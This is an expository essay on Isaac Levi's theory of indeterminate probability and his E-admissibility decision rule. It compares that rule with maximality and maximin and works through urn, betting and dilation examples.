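# Isaac Levi's indeterminate probability and its use in reasoning about AI agents

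## Levi's account of belief: sets of permissible probabilities

Isaac Levi (1930–2018) was an American philosopher in the pragmatist tradition who wrote on belief, probability and rational choice. According to *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, by his former student Seidenfeld, Levi took his doctorate at Columbia University, taught in Cleveland from 1957, and returned to Columbia in 1970 for the rest of his career. His best-known thesis is that a rational person may treat many probability functions as permissible at once, whereas the orthodox theory allows only one. He set it out in the article *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974, reprinted in 2016) and the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980).

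In the orthodox Bayesian theory, a person who is unsure whether it will rain believes that it will to some degree, measured by a number from 0 to 1. A probability function assigns such a number to every proposition under consideration. Certainties get 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The agent uses these numbers to compare options by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the utility of each possible outcome (how much the agent values it) multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all the outcomes. For someone who cares only about money, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair die lands six has an expected utility of 10 × 1/6, or about $1.67, so it is worth buying at $1 but not at $2.

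An agent updates its probabilities on new information by conditionalization. When it learns E, its new probability for X is the old probability of X and E together, divided by the old probability of E. If a person hears that the die landed on an even number, their probability for a six rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, and the ticket doubles in value. The agent's probabilities before it learns E are called its priors.

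Levi kept nearly all of this, but he rejected the further claim that an ideally rational agent has exactly one probability function. He called people who make that claim strict Bayesians.

### Imprecise and indeterminate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of what degree of belief one should have that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Most people cannot say why it should be 0.75 rather than 0.7497. A strict Bayesian would say that the person is committed to an exact number, but introspection and questioning are too crude to find it. The statistician I. J. Good compared the mind to a black box whose contents are only partly visible. On this view, a set of probability functions lists guesses about the one function inside the box. Levi reserved the word "imprecise" for this situation.

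Levi thought a different situation mattered more. An agent may know its own beliefs perfectly and still conclude that the evidence does not favour any one probability function over the others in some range. It then regards all of them as permissible for computing expected utility. Levi called such a probability judgment "indeterminate". In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) wrote that the refusal to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary.

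The distinction matters because human frailty is no objection to strict Bayesianism. Every demanding theory of rationality requires more memory, calculation and composure than people have, and a strict Bayesian can admit this. But the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman had objected that definite probabilities are arbitrary when no statistical knowledge supports them. Levi complained that strict Bayesians reinterpreted this objection as an admission of poor self-knowledge. He claimed that even an ideally rational, superhuman agent ought not always to have a single probability function.

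Seidenfeld shows that the two situations differ in practice as well. In his example, with figures filled in, an agent's range for some proposition is 0.2 to 0.6. In one choice, option A is better if the probability is below 0.4 and option B if it is above. In another, option C is better if the probability is above 0.25 and option D if it is below. A strict Bayesian who finds A and B equally acceptable is committed to a probability of exactly 0.4, and so must choose C over D. An agent whose probability is indeterminate may choose either option in each pair, since each is better at some probability in the range.

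Levi wrote the 1985 paper because Richard Jeffrey, a prominent Bayesian, had taken Levi's sets of functions to be the same as his own. Jeffrey's theory also involves sets of functions, because many different pairs of probability and utility functions can fit a single complete ranking of preferences. But an agent with indeterminate probabilities need not have such a ranking. Jeffrey later conceded the point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. The vocabulary is still confusing because most later writers use "imprecise probability" for both situations.

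Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, insisted that permissible functions are neither true nor false, and that it makes no sense to ask how probable each of them is. Each is a standard that the agent has not ruled out for evaluating its options. This differs from uncertainty about a coin's chance of landing heads, where a person can be unsure whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.6 because there is a fact about what it is.

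### From full belief to the credal set

Levi's model of belief has two parts. The first is the state of full belief, K, which is everything the agent takes as certain at a time, including background theory as well as observation. K determines which possibilities are serious. Levi thought an agent could be certain of something now and still have good reason to give it up later.

K does not settle the agent's probabilities by itself, because two people can agree on every fact and still differ over how probable those facts make a hypothesis. So the agent also needs a rule, its confirmational commitment C, which assigns a set of probability functions to each state of full belief it might come to be in. The set for the present state, C(K), is the agent's credal set. Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), placed four requirements on C:

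- Coherence: every function Q in C(K) obeys the probability calculus, including the multiplication rule Q(x and z | y) = Q(x | z and y) × Q(z | y).
- Consistency: C(K) has at least one member if K is consistent and none if K is contradictory.
- Convexity: if Q₁ and Q₂ are in C(K), so is every weighted average αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₂, where α lies between 0 and 1 (for conditional probabilities, this holds for each condition y separately).
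- Confirmational conditionalization: if e is consistent with K, the credal set for K with e added consists of exactly the functions that come from conditionalizing each member of C(K) on e.

A strict Bayesian adds a fifth requirement, uniqueness, which requires C(K) to have exactly one member whenever K is consistent. Levi rejected uniqueness but accepted the other four. He called himself a weak Bayesian in 2002 and had defended much the same position as "quasi Bayesian" in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999).

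An urn example from the 2002 paper shows how K and C together determine the permissible probabilities. A fair coin decides whether someone will draw a ball from urn A or urn B. Urn A holds 90 red balls and 10 blue. Urn B holds either 90 red, 1 white and 9 blue, or 80 red, 1 white and 19 blue, and nothing in K indicates which. Suppose C permits every probability from 0 to 1 for the hypothesis that urn B holds 90 red balls. If that hypothesis gets probability 1, the probability of drawing a red ball is ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.90. If it gets probability 0, the probability of red is ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.85. The other permissible functions give values between 0.85 and 0.90.

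| Ball | If urn B has 90 red | If urn B has 80 red | Range before the toss | Range after tails (urn B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| White | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Blue | 0.095 | 0.145 | 0.095 to 0.145 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

(The paper misprints 0.145 as 0.195, which would make the three probabilities add up to 1.05.) The last column comes from conditionalizing every function in the set on tails. This doubles the width of the range for red, an effect called dilation. Levi built the case for a dispute with his friend Henry Kyburg, who would have kept the narrower range.

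The credal set here depends on C as well as K. Someone with the same full beliefs but a C that gives the two hypotheses about urn B equal probability would assign red a probability of exactly 0.875, and both agents would be coherent.

Separating K from C also shows that the usual account of learning assumes C stays the same as the agent learns. Confirmational conditionalization constrains only how the credal sets that C assigns to different states of full belief at a given time are related to one another. The familiar instruction to update by conditionalization follows only if C doesn't change. Levi denied that rationality requires an agent to keep the same C, so he allowed agents to make what is in effect a change of priors.

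### Why priors must be open to revision

Levi's main argument against the strict Bayesians depends on that kind of change. Harold Jeffreys and Rudolf Carnap had hoped to derive a single correct prior from logic. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage doubted that anyone could, and Levi agreed. On this view, a rational agent may adopt any coherent prior. But Ramsey, de Finetti and (most of the time) Savage still required each agent to have a precise prior, and Levi thought this requirement made their position untenable.

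Levi compared a precise prior with a full belief. A person may reasonably be certain of something that logic does not guarantee. But if that belief is seriously challenged, the person should be able to examine it without assuming that it is true or that it is false, which means suspending judgment for a while. A precise prior that logic does not require is just as opinionated, so it should be open to challenge too. Suppose the agent has prior Q₁ and a challenger proposes Q₂. Either keeping Q₁ or switching straight to Q₂ would take a side before any inquiry. To avoid begging the question, the agent must treat both functions as permissible, which means having an indeterminate probability.

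The same reasoning covers disagreement between two people. Levi (2007) says in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* that they should retreat to the full beliefs they share and to a credal set containing every probability function either of them permits, along with the averages of those functions. Seidenfeld, describing the parallel retreat from conflicting full beliefs, adds that each party must respect the other's opinion, since otherwise neither has any reason to retreat.

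A strict Bayesian can largely resist this argument. In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi (2005) granted that nobody has to justify keeping a prior until there is good reason to doubt it. He called this confirmational inertia, and contrasted it with confirmational tenacity, the policy of never changing one's rule. A strict Bayesian who adopts tenacity, and holds that probabilities should change only by conditionalizing on new evidence, contradicts nothing in the argument. But it follows, strangely, that two people with the same evidence and different priors must each admit that the other's starting point was rational, even though each would be irrational ever to leave their own.

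The comparison with full belief is also weak in one respect. Someone who begs the question about a fact risks ending up with a falsehood, but Levi held that priors are neither true nor false and said that an agent risks no error by discarding a permissible function. It is then less clear what question a direct change of prior would beg. A narrower point still holds, which is that an agent who assesses the proposed change by expected utilities assumes the prior under dispute if it computes them with Q₁, and the rival prior if it computes them with Q₂.

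A strict Bayesian who accepts the demand for neutrality might try to meet it by mixing the priors, but a mixture is a compromise that settles on one probability. Levi worked through an example in 1982, in a dispute with Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Suppose one prior gives a tennis player a 0.9 probability of winning and the other gives 0.1. Weights of x and 1 − x produce 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which is a single number for any given x. Equal weights give 0.5, and an agent that adopts 0.5 is no longer undecided between 0.9 and 0.1, because it has ruled out both in favour of a third opinion. Equal weights also need a defence like any others, since anyone who prefers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 can raise the original complaint again.

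Mixtures are proper when the weights have a basis. If a second fair coin had decided the contents of urn B, the agent would have to give red a probability of 0.875, and Levi would have agreed. The argument for indeterminacy applies when the weights have no basis, and to people who think that reasons can bear on priors. It does not show that the tenacious Bayesian is inconsistent.

An agent that retreats to a neutral position also needs a way out of it. If every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible for the 90-red hypothesis about urn B, no run of draws that both hypotheses allow will narrow the range, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1. For this reason Levi did not recommend maximal indeterminacy as a standing policy. He sketched one way to narrow the set before an experiment. The inquirer gives each hypothesis a weight M, for the value of the information gained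 by rejecting it, and sets a threshold q. The inquirer rejects a hypothesis if its probability falls below q times M. The permissible priors are those under which no hypothesis would be rejected before the data come in. With two hypotheses, weights of ½ and q at 0.4, these are the priors between 0.2 and 0.8. One blue ball from urn B then moves the range for the 90-red hypothesis to roughly 0.11 to 0.65, so the agent can learn. But the result depends on M and q, which the inquirer supplies, and Levi described such proposals as fragments of an account of how commitments should change.

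### Convexity and independence

Convexity is the most criticized of the four requirements, because it makes an agent who is torn between two functions also permit every average of them. Levi answered in *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". On his view, a person who suspends judgment should not rule out in advance any position that might resolve the conflict.

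But averaging can destroy a judgement that both sides share, such as independence. Suppose a coin's bias towards heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Two tosses are independent under each function, meaning that the probability of two heads is the product of the separate probabilities, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in one case and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the other. The even mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss, so independence would require a probability of 0.25 for two heads, but the mixture gives 0.34. The psychologist Duncan Luce raised this problem with Levi in the 1970s, and many others repeated it.

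*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013; first presented in 1992) illustrates the difficulty with a pair of losing bets. An agent thinks that a coin's probability of heads, p, lies somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and that the tosses are independent. It sets its odds by averaging each outcome's probability at the two extremes, which gives 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads followed by tails. An opponent sells the agent a $100 ticket on two heads for $13 and buys from it a $150 ticket on heads followed by tails for $25.50. Both prices are fair by the agent's odds, but the opponent's expected profit is −250p² + 150p − 12.50 dollars, which is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive between them, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

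Coins may not be the best example for this objection, however. An agent who is unsure whether the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 should treat the tosses as connected, since a first head is evidence for the higher bias. Under the even mixture, it raises the probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.68. Likewise, someone who thought p was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 would post the odds in the betting example and expect to break even. The objection has more force when no unknown chance links the events. For example, one expert might give each of two unrelated events a probability of 0.2, while another gives each 0.8. Mixing their probabilities makes the events dependent, even though both experts are sure that neither event bears on the other.

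Levi replied that once probabilities are indeterminate, an agent can judge only whether one proposition is relevant to another, in the sense that learning the one would change the credal set for the other. The experts' case supports this. Across all the averages of the two functions, the probability of the second event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Conditionalizing every average on the first event's happening, or on its not happening, leaves that range unchanged. The credal set as a whole therefore preserves the judgment of irrelevance, although most of its individual members violate independence.

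The agent loses the multiplication rule for independent events, which lets people build a large probability model out of small pieces. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) points out that definitions of independence that are equivalent for a single probability function are not equivalent for convex sets, and that one can require a joint probability to factorize either function by function or for the set as a whole. Kyburg and Pittarelli preferred to drop convexity and keep only the functions that respect the independence the agent believes in. Levi's case against them is weak on this point. Even if a neutral agent must leave room for compromises, he gave no clear reason why these should be weighted averages of whole probability functions rather than, say, independent functions with intermediate values. The encyclopedia's appendix also notes this gap.

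Levi continued to endorse convexity, but in 2007 he conceded that his points about revising priors require only the rejection of uniqueness. The difference between the two positions matters again when the agent has to act, because an option can be best under an average of two probability functions even though it is not best under either one.

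## How to choose when probabilities are indeterminate

An agent with several permissible probability functions can't simply choose the option with the highest expected utility, because that option may differ from one function to another. Levi held that the agent may choose any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one of the functions. He called such options E-admissible, where the E stands for expectation.

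The full definition also covers values, since Levi thought an agent could be undecided about those too. Let 𝒫 be the credal set and 𝒰 the set of utility functions that the agent treats as permissible. Write E(P, U, o) for the expected utility of option o computed with P and U. An option o on a menu is E-admissible if there is at least one P in 𝒫 and one U in 𝒰 such that

E(P, U, o) ≥ E(P, U, o′) for every option o′ on the menu.

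The agent may pair any permissible P with any permissible U. Levi (2006) pointed out in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that two people who disagree about both probabilities and values therefore have four pairs to consider when they decide together. Seidenfeld notes that the definition reduces to maximizing expected utility if 𝒫 and 𝒰 have one member each. The examples below use a single utility function, so only the probabilities vary.

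### The rival rules

Maximality is more permissive than E-admissibility. It allows an option unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every permissible function. The economist Amartya Sen defended a rule of this kind in the theory of social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley adopted it for sets of probabilities. An E-admissible option must do at least as well as every rival under the same function, while a maximal option may do so under a different function for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal. The rules agree when there are only two options, but with three or more, an option can be maximal without being E-admissible.

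Under maximin, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who opposed Levi in the dispute about the tennis player, required this rule. Walley treated it as one optional way of choosing among maximal options.

All three rules agree with ordinary expected utility theory when the credal set has one member. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues including Levi, presents them as competing extensions of that theory. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that as better information shrinks the credal set, E-admissibility and maximality can only remove options from the permitted set, whereas maximin usually selects a single option even when the agent is completely ignorant.

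### Two gambles and a safe option

In his 1999 paper, Levi used two versions of an example to compare the rules. Exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true. The agent can take gamble G1, take gamble G2, or refuse both (R). Its utility equals its winnings in dollars. Let x be the probability of H1, and suppose that every x from 0 to 1 is permissible.

| Option | Version 1: if H1, if H2 | Version 1: expectation | Version 2: if H1, if H2 | Version 2: expectation |
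|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 55, −45 | 100x − 45 | 45, −55 | 100x − 55 |
| G2 | −45, 55 | 55 − 100x | −55, 45 | 45 − 100x |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In version 1 the expectations of G1 and G2 add up to 10 at every x, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. G1 is best when x is 0.5 or higher, G2 is best when x is 0.5 or lower, and R is never best. Levi therefore forbids R when all three options are available. Maximality permits R, because it is better than G1 when x is below 0.45 and better than G2 when x is above 0.55. Maximin requires R, because each gamble's expectation can fall to −45 and R's never falls below 0.

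Version 2 reduces every payoff of the gambles by $10. The two gambles' expectations now add up to −$10, and R is the best option for any x from 0.45 to 0.55. All three options are E-admissible.

Levi objected that maximality gives the same verdict in both versions. In each version, for any two options, each is better than the other at some permissible x. Because maximality compares options only in pairs, it cannot distinguish version 2, where R is the best of the three at some permissible x, from version 1, where R is never the best. He also argued, by analogy with full belief, that nobody should judge an option admissible if no permissible function makes it best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true. Levi had allowed maximality in certain special cases in 1980, but he withdrew the exception after criticism from Seidenfeld.

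Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that Levi's rule was not cautious enough. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli 2013) illustrates their objection with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Two risky acts each have an expected utility of −197 at worst, while a safe act is worth 0. These figures would result if the risky acts were guessing heads and guessing tails, with a correct guess worth 1,000 and a wrong one −995. At every probability in that range, at least one guess would then have an expected utility of 2.5 or more, so the safe act is not E-admissible, although it seems to Pittarelli to be the rational choice. Ordinary risk aversion can't justify the safe act, because the utilities already reflect how much the agent minds losing. The case for it has to be that unreliable probabilities call for extra caution.

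Maximin can also be too cautious. In another of Pittarelli's cases, one act has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and the other has an expected utility between 4.7 and 950. Maximin selects the first act because its minimum is 0.1 higher. Both acts are E-admissible, so Levi's rule allows the agent to choose the second.

### What convexity changes

Version 2 also shows why it matters whether a credal set includes the averages of its members. Suppose that only x = 0 and x = 1 are permissible. G2 is best at x = 0, with an expectation of 45, and G1 is best at x = 1. R is best at neither, so it is no longer E-admissible. Convexity makes R E-admissible again because it adds every value in between, including 0.5, where R is worth 0 and both gambles are worth −5.

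Levi used a political example to argue that this is the right result. George wants to keep fighting a war, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. On a scale where each man's best option is 1 and his worst is 0, Levi calls the compromise "second worst" if both men place it below 0.5 and "second best" if both place it at 0.5 or above. Given convexity, the compromise is E-admissible if it is second best but not if it is second worst. R is second worst in version 1, where it scores 0.45 on this scale under both extreme functions, and second best in version 2, where it scores 0.55. Levi found this dividing line attractive and counted it in favour of convexity.

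Levi went too far in saying that the compromise is admissible whenever it is not second worst. If George values the compromise at 0.6 and Tony values it at 0.1, it is not second worst by Levi's definition, but no weighted average of their opinions makes it best. The compromise compares best with the extreme options when the two opinions have equal weight. Each extreme option is then worth 0.5, so the compromise is E-admissible only if the values George and Tony give it add up to at least 1.

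### Security and choice consistency

E-admissibility often leaves several options open. Levi allowed the agent to choose among them by a secondary standard, such as security. An option is S-admissible if its minimum expected utility is the highest among the E-admissible options. Levi also allowed agents to use a different standard, or to measure security differently, for example by the worst possible outcome instead of the minimum expected utility.

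Levi denied that appealing to security is pessimistic. The agent considers security only after its probability judgments have eliminated all the options they can. Choosing the safest remaining option expresses a further value and does not imply that bad outcomes are likely.

| Rule | Permitted in version 1 | Permitted in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | G1, G2 | G1, G2, R |
| S-admissibility | G1, G2 | R |
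| Maximality | G1, G2, R | G1, G2, R |
| Maximin | R | R |

Because E-admissibility is applied before S-admissibility, adding an option can, oddly, make a previously rejected option acceptable. If the agent in version 1 can choose only between G1 and R, both are E-admissible, and S-admissibility selects R because it has the higher minimum. If G2 is added, R is no longer E-admissible, and the agent may choose G1 because G1 and G2 tie on security.

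This violates a standard condition of consistent choice, which Sen labelled α: an option that is choosable from a menu must remain choosable when other options are removed. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) gives the example of a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out.

E-admissibility without the security test satisfies α, because an option that is not best under any permissible function cannot become best when more options are added. But it violates Sen's γ and β. γ says that an option choosable from each of two menus is choosable from the two combined. In version 1, R is E-admissible against G1 alone and against G2 alone, but not against both. β says that if two options are both choosable from a menu, then when options are added, either both remain choosable or neither does. G1 and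 R are both choosable from the menu containing only them, but once G2 is added, only G1 is. Maximality violates only β. Maximin satisfies all three conditions because it ranks all the options by a single number, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin counted this in its favour.

Levi replied that the conditions are appropriate only if choices reveal a complete ranking, which an agent with indeterminate probabilities need not have. The agent regards G1, G2 and R as not comparable in expected utility, so its choices have no stable order to reveal. Nehring's *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) likewise argues that choices meant to be robust depend on the menu and may legitimately violate consistency conditions. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under E-admissibility, maximality and maximin, violating β and γ does not make the agent accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, provided that each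 rule requires the agent to prefer each bet in the set to not betting.

The reply explains the failure of γ better than the failure of α. R is better than G1 at some values of x and better than G2 at others, but never better than both at once, so R can be chosen from each pair but not from all three. In the case of α, however, adding G2 does not change how risky G1 is. An agent that chose R over G1 for security must now set that concern aside, because Levi applies the test of E-admissibility first. Whether this switch is reasonable depends on whether E-admissibility should come before security.

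### Randomized options

One argument for giving the test priority is that an option that fails it does worse than some randomized option. Suppose that in version 1 the agent can also toss a fair coin and take G1 on heads and G2 on tails. The expected payoff is ½ × 55 + ½ × (−45) = 5 whether H1 or H2 is true, so this mixture beats R under every permissible function. Once the mixture is available, all three rules reject R. In version 2 the mixture is worth −5, so R beats it.

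The margin by which a random mix of options beats a maximal option can be small. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Option A pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and it is both maximal and the maximin choice. Option B pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and option C pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing B with a probability of 20% and C with a probability of 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is 0.05 more than A pays.

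No mixture of options can do better than an E-admissible option under every permissible probability function. An E-admissible option does at least as well as every rival under some permissible function P, so it also does at least as well under P as any mixture of those rivals. Schervish and colleagues prove a converse for credal sets that are convex and closed, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary points. Any option that is not E-admissible does worse, under every permissible function, than some mixture of E-admissible options. So for such sets, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if all mixtures are available, as Walley had shown. The two rules can still disagree if the set lacks some of its boundary points.

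Maximin choices are also E-admissible under these conditions when the mixtures come from a finite menu. Let v be the highest minimum expectation that any mixture achieves. By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is a permissible function P* under which no mixture has an expectation above v. The maximin choice has an expectation of at least v under every permissible function, including P*, so it maximizes expectation under P*. In version 1, v is 5, P* gives H1 a probability of 0.5, and the maximin choice is the even mixture of G1 and G2.

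Walley thought it reasonable to assume that all mixtures are available, but Levi considered such cases exceptional. If every menu had to include all mixtures of its members, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and economists could not infer preferences from such choices. A coin toss also helps only an agent that will abide by the result. If the coin selects G1 and a maximin agent is still free to take R, it will take R, because G1's minimum expectation is −45.

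Levi's point weakens the case against maximality, however. If the agent can't randomize, the fact that a mixture would have been better than R gives it no obvious reason to avoid R. Bradley, who prefers maximality, asks why an option's failure on some larger menu should matter to someone choosing from a smaller one. Levi has to rely on the principle that a choice must be best by some permissible standard. The underlying commitment, which he stated in a 2005 talk partly reproduced in the slides *Isaac Levi* (2019), is that agents who are free to have indeterminate probabilities and values should otherwise stay as close to Bayesian ideas as possible. Someone who doesn't share that commitment and can't randomize can reasonably keep R as an option in version 1.

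### Computing the E-admissible options

To test whether an option is E-admissible, one looks for a permissible probability function under which it does at least as well as each of its rivals. If there are m possible states, the unknowns are their probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. The credal set supplies further restrictions, such as "p₁ is at most 0.7". Each rival then adds one inequality:

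p₁(u₁ − v₁) + … + pₘ(uₘ − vₘ) ≥ 0,

where uₖ is the utility of the tested option in state k and vₖ is that of the rival. The option is E-admissible exactly when some set of probabilities satisfies all the conditions. For R in version 1, the inequalities require x to be at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, which is impossible. In version 2 they require x to be at least 0.45 and at most 0.55.

If linear inequalities define the credal set, this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. According to Troffaes, a menu of n options needs n such programs. Maximality needs up to n² − n, one for each ordered pair of options, though each program is smaller. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) describes how to save work by dropping an option from further comparisons as soon as it is found not to be maximal.

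Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, nevertheless says that checking E-admissibility takes much more computation than checking maximality. This is apparently because he considers a special class of credal sets for which a simple formula gives the lowest expectation, so the comparisons for maximality need no linear programs. In either setting, a quick first step is to discard any option whose highest expectation is below another option's lowest, since such an option cannot be maximal or E-admissible. The linear programs also require known utilities. If both the probabilities and the utilities are unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

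*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) starts from choices instead of probabilities. The agent reports which options it would definitely reject from certain menus, and an algorithm works out what E-admissibility then implies for other menus. Rejecting an option means that, under each permissible probability function, at least one of the remaining options is better. The better option may differ from one function to another, so the algorithm divides the problem into cases and solves a set of linear inequalities for each. The number of cases can grow quickly as the agent reports more rejections.

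This method does not require the credal set to be convex. Suppose an agent reports only that it would reject R from the three options in version 2. The permissible values of x are then those below 0.45 and those above 0.55. Levi's convexity requirement would add the values in between and make R E-admissible again. By his standards, the agent can reject R only if all its permissible values of x are below 0.45 or all are above 0.55.

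## Strict Bayesian objections and decisions under deep uncertainty

Levi's rule covers a single choice from a fixed set of options, but agents usually make a series of choices and learn things in between. Strict Bayesians argue that an agent with indeterminate probabilities is bad at both making sequences of choices and learning.

### Bets in sequence

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes an agent who cares only about money. Someone offers it bet A on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and immediately afterwards bet B. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion of H won't change. Let p be the probability of H.

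| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A strict Bayesian accepts bet A if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, and so always accepts at least one. If every p from 0.1 to 0.8 is permissible, A's expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility therefore allows the agent to refuse A and then refuse B, although accepting both would have earned it $5 for certain. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would do this, but concedes that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

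Walley raised an earlier version of this worry, about the gambles G1 and G2. If an agent chooses between G1 and refusing, and later between G2 and refusing, maximin requires it to refuse both times. It gets nothing, although the two gambles together pay $10 whichever hypothesis is true. Levi did not think this was a problem. An agent that expects both choices should consider them together and take both gambles. An agent that doesn't expect the second choice faces no difficulty when it makes the first, and one that is unsure can include that uncertainty in its calculations.

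Elga's agent expects both offers, so under Levi's reply it should choose among the four rows of the table. "Neither" is worse than "both" at every p, so it is not E-admissible. A alone is best when p is at most 0.4, B alone is best when p is at least 0.6, and taking both is best in between. The agent therefore may not reject both bets, which is the choice Elga objects to, but the other three plans are permissible.

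But the agent also has to carry out its plan. Suppose it decides to take only B. Once it has refused A, it faces a new menu, B or nothing, and both options are E-admissible, so it may drop the plan. Levi could add a rule that agents must follow through, but then an agent that had just refused A would have to accept B, while one with the same beliefs and values that had never heard of A could refuse B.

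A security test closes this gap if the agent can predict its own later choice. If it has accepted A, it will take B, because both bets together guarantee $5, whereas A alone has an expected gain as low as −$5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, because B's expected gain could be −$7.50. Accepting A therefore yields $5 and refusing it yields nothing, so the agent accepts both bets. Elga originally listed maximin among the rules that fail, but withdrew that claim for this reason in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). The same reasoning protects an agent that follows Levi's S-admissibility, but not one that uses E-admissibility alone and cannot bind itself to a plan.

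Elga also considered agents who bet according to the midpoint of their range, which is 0.45 here. To them, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could support an exact price, so betting by the midpoint undermines the reason for having a range.

Philosophers still disagree about how an agent with imprecise probabilities should make decisions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue against Elga that such agents can make reasonable sequences of decisions. But in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019), Bradley finds that rules proposed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud all have trouble justifying a preference for known odds when the choices are spread over time.

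### Dilation and total ignorance

The security test has its own drawback. Elga notes in his errata that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of dilation, which one of Levi's urn examples illustrates.

Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball at random from one of the urns. The agent wins if the ball is black and came from C, or white and came from D. The chance of winning is 0.9 whichever urn is used. Let c be the prior probability that the urn is C. Once the agent sees that the ball is black, it has won only if the urn is C, which has the probability

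0.9c / (0.9c + 0.1(1 − c)).

The last column below supposes that the person puts the ball back and draws a second black ball from the same urn.

| Permissible values of c | Probability of having won, before looking | After one black ball | After two black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.997 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

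If the first ball is white, the range after one draw is the same. An agent with the middle range therefore knows before it looks that its precise probability of 0.9 will become a wide range whichever colour it sees. Each function in the set behaves normally on its own. The function with c = 0.8 gives 0.97 after black and 0.69 after white, and these average to 0.9 when weighted by the probabilities of the two colours. The function with c = 0.2 moves the opposite way, so the two functions give different probabilities after the draw.

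Suppose the agent can bet on having won, gaining $10 if it has and losing $30 if it hasn't. Before it looks, the bet has an expected value of $6. After either colour, the bet's lowest expected value is −$2.31, so a maximin agent refuses it. If the agent foresees this, it will pay almost $6 not to see the ball. Levi's security test gives the same result, because taking and refusing the bet are both E-admissible after the draw. Levi could recommend the plan of looking and then betting regardless, but the agent would again need some way to stick to it.

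Kyburg avoided this kind of dilation by keeping the probability of a win at 0.9. On his theory, an agent bases its probabilities on known frequencies in a class of similar cases, and it should usually use the most specific class available. Here that class is draws that produce a black ball, but the frequency of wins in it could be anything from 0 to 1. When a specific class gives a range that contains the range from a broader class, Kyburg tells the agent to use the broader one. The agent therefore uses the class of all such draws, 90% of which are wins.

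Levi pointed out that after a black ball is drawn, "the agent has won" and "the urn is C" are equivalent. The agent must therefore go from having no idea which urn is in use to giving C a probability of 0.9 after a single draw. Conditionalization gives exactly 0.9 only if c was 0.5. Levi described this as getting "something for nothing", because Kyburg's agent ends up where an even prior would have put it, even though Kyburg says it has no grounds to adopt that prior.

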